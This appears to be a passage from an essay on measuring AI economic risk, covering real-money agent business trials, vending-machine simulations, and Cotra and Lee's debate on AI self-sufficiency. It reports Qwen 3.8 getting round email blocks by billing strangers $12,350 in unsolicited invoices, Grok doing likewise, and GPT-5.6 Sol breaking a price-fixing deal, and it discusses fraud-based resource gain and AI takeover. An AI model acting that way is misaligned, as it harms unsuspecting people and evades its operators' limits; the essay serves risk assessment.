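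In the trial with seven agents, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered to check public software projects for problems. When email providers blocked its messages, it switched to sending invoices through a payment service and billed strangers $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered. Grok 4.5 sent another $81 in unsolicited invoices. In total, the agents billed $12,431 and received nothing from customers. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and canceled the invoices.

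Make Me a Million-Bench ranks models by average profit, and the order is almost the reverse of what sales would suggest:

| Model | Sales | Average result per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | −$89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | −$203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | −$256 |

Astra came first because it spent little. According to Faisal, it spent $65 per business on advertising and refused to accept websites' terms of service. An agent that did nothing would have beaten all three models. Fable's average depends heavily on one business, a printer of funeral programs that lost $503. Without it, Fable's average loss would have been about $128. Net earnings are the right measure for this risk, but 77 hours is too short for them to show which model is better at business, because a new company usually spends money before it earns any.

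The experiments may also understate what agents could earn by ignoring the rules. Make Me a Million-Bench banned unsolicited messages to potential customers, and Bottleneck Labs intervened when strangers complained. Qwen's invoices averaged $247. If two of the fifty recipients had paid, Qwen would have received $494, more than the average agent's cost of $451 in that trial, including computing. Anyone assessing the risk of AI systems gaining resources therefore has to consider fraud as well as honest trade.

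However, the organizers provided the bank accounts and payment services, so the results don't show whether an agent could get through a bank's identity checks without help.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, is more optimistic about agents' abilities. He told Fortune (2026) that they already run real businesses, hire staff and pass labor inspections without a human decision-maker. The café supports part of this claim. Its agent arranged the electricity, advertised jobs and obtained a permit for outdoor seating, but it also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. Running a business without human decisions is a real ability, but no startup trial has yet shown that an agent can do it and cover its costs.

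Simulations allow much longer tests. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a benchmark in which an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance. Andon Labs, which built the benchmark, estimates that a good human strategy would make around $63,000. In a related test, three models ran competing machines, and Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance at $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. Competition lowers everyone's earnings, so the $11,182 isn't directly comparable with the $63,000. Both tests measure whether an agent can manage stock, prices and suppliers over a long period, but the simulated customers may be easier or harder to win than real ones.

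An agent looking for money needs only one business that works, so an average across trades would understate the danger. The appropriate measure is the highest net earnings in any line of business the agent can enter. In Make Me a Million-Bench, the best of the 15 businesses lost $18. But picking the best result afterwards favors lucky runs, so a tester who finds a profitable business should run it again before concluding that the agent can earn a living from it.

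### Surviving without people

A system with plenty of money would still depend on the people who run power plants and make computer chips. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI testing organization METR, proposed a test for when AI systems no longer need people. They would pass if they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had suggested a similar definition of artificial general intelligence in 2025.

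The test matters for the risk of human extinction because AI systems that killed everyone before they could pass it would also destroy themselves. Cotra, writing in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, doesn't treat failing the test as a sign of safety, since AI systems might take control of the world while still relying on people for essential physical work.

To pass, AI systems would have to keep the electricity on, repair data centers, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips. They would also have to build the robots that do these jobs, and find new materials or power sources when the old ones ran out. If they can do 99 of 100 essential jobs and can't do the last, their average is 99%, but they will eventually stop working. This is a bottleneck in its most extreme form. The condition is

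min s(j) ≥ the level needed to keep going

where s(j) is how well AI can do essential job j without people. The average has almost no bearing on it.

AI systems might find ways around a job they can't do. A shortage of quartz miners would stop mattering if chips no longer needed mined quartz. Cotra thinks very capable systems might even skip humanoid robots and develop tiny self-copying machines based on biology. It is therefore better to list essential functions, such as "obtain material for computing", and give each the score of the best available method. The weakest function then decides the result:

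self-sufficiency = min over functions (max over methods of s)

Nobody has good data for this formula. Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, discuss a simpler measurement. Cotra wants researchers to map everything that goes into producing and running AI, count the people it still needs and track that number over time. With n(j) for the people now needed in job j and a(j) for the share of their work that AI can take over, the number is

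H = Σ n(j) × [1 − a(j)]

This is a headcount, like the one for job loss, but it covers only the jobs that AI depends on, in every country. Cotra guesses that H is now in the tens of millions. H reaches zero only when AI can do every task in these jobs, so the sum and the minimum agree at that point, but the sum gives earlier warning. Cotra points out that once AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people, a small group of coerced workers or willing helpers could be enough.

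Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, expects the last part to be very slow. He thinks machines will often do 99% of a job and people the remaining 1%, and that those people have to be where the work is. Suppose 1,000 mines employ ten people each and AI takes over 99% of their work. The formula gives H = 100, but if every mine needs one person on site, the real number is 1,000.

Lee also doubts that robots will soon match human hands, or run for years at a reasonable cost without frequent repairs. Another obstacle is that thousands of workers in Taiwan's chip factories have unwritten knowledge of how to set up and fix particular machines. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories without them. Weights based on US labor statistics would leave these workers out.

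Cotra replies that companies have strong financial reasons to train AI on this kind of work, and that more capable systems could learn the rest by reading manuals and experimenting. She also thinks robots are limited more by their control software than by their bodies. Cotra considers self-sufficient AI more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty. They agree on much of the evidence that would change their minds, including the number and cost of humanoid robots and the quality of their hands.

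In another post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests measuring how much a sector's output would fall if people stopped working in it:

loss = 1 − output without people / output with people

Cotra estimates that removing people would have cut output by 100% in every major sector throughout history, since machines such as tractors couldn't work without them. Machines reach "adequacy" when this loss first drops below 100%, meaning they can produce something alone, however slowly. They reach "parity" when removing AI would reduce output more than removing people would. For example, a sector would be past parity if removing people cut output by 60% and removing AI cut it by 80%. At "supremacy" the loss is negative, meaning output would rise without people because they get in the way. Adequacy across the whole of AI production would come close to the self-sufficiency test.

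No one can test this by removing everyone from an industry, but a company could keep people out of one automated plant for a week and record what stops. A week would be too short to catch the rare breakdowns that Lee worries about. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index provide no s(j) for mining, construction or machine repair, and any of these could have the lowest s(j).

### Matching the total to the risk

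| Risk | Suitable aggregate | Best available data | What existing benchmarks of paid work leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Sum, weighted by employment | OEWS headcounts, with actual job losses by occupation and region | Physical work, care and most other work with people |
| Lost income and tax revenue | Sum, weighted by wage bill or tax paid | OEWS pay and tax records | Physical and interpersonal parts of well-paid jobs, such as surgery and negotiation |
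| Gradual disempowerment | Sum, weighted by wage bill, for economic influence; minimum across functions for a government's dependence on people | Labor's share of GDP, sources of tax revenue, and staffing of armies, police forces and government offices | Military service, policing and the judgment to refuse an order |
| AI systems gaining resources | Maximum net earnings in any line of business | Trials with real money, such as Make Me a Million-Bench | Finding clients, passing identity checks, competing on price and paying running costs |
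| AI systems surviving without people | Minimum across essential functions | No full data yet; a count of the people AI production still needs would be a start | Mining, construction, repair and unwritten knowledge |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | Maximum, compared with a capability threshold for each ability | AI companies' and government institutes' safety tests | Most of the dangerous abilities themselves, and laboratory work |
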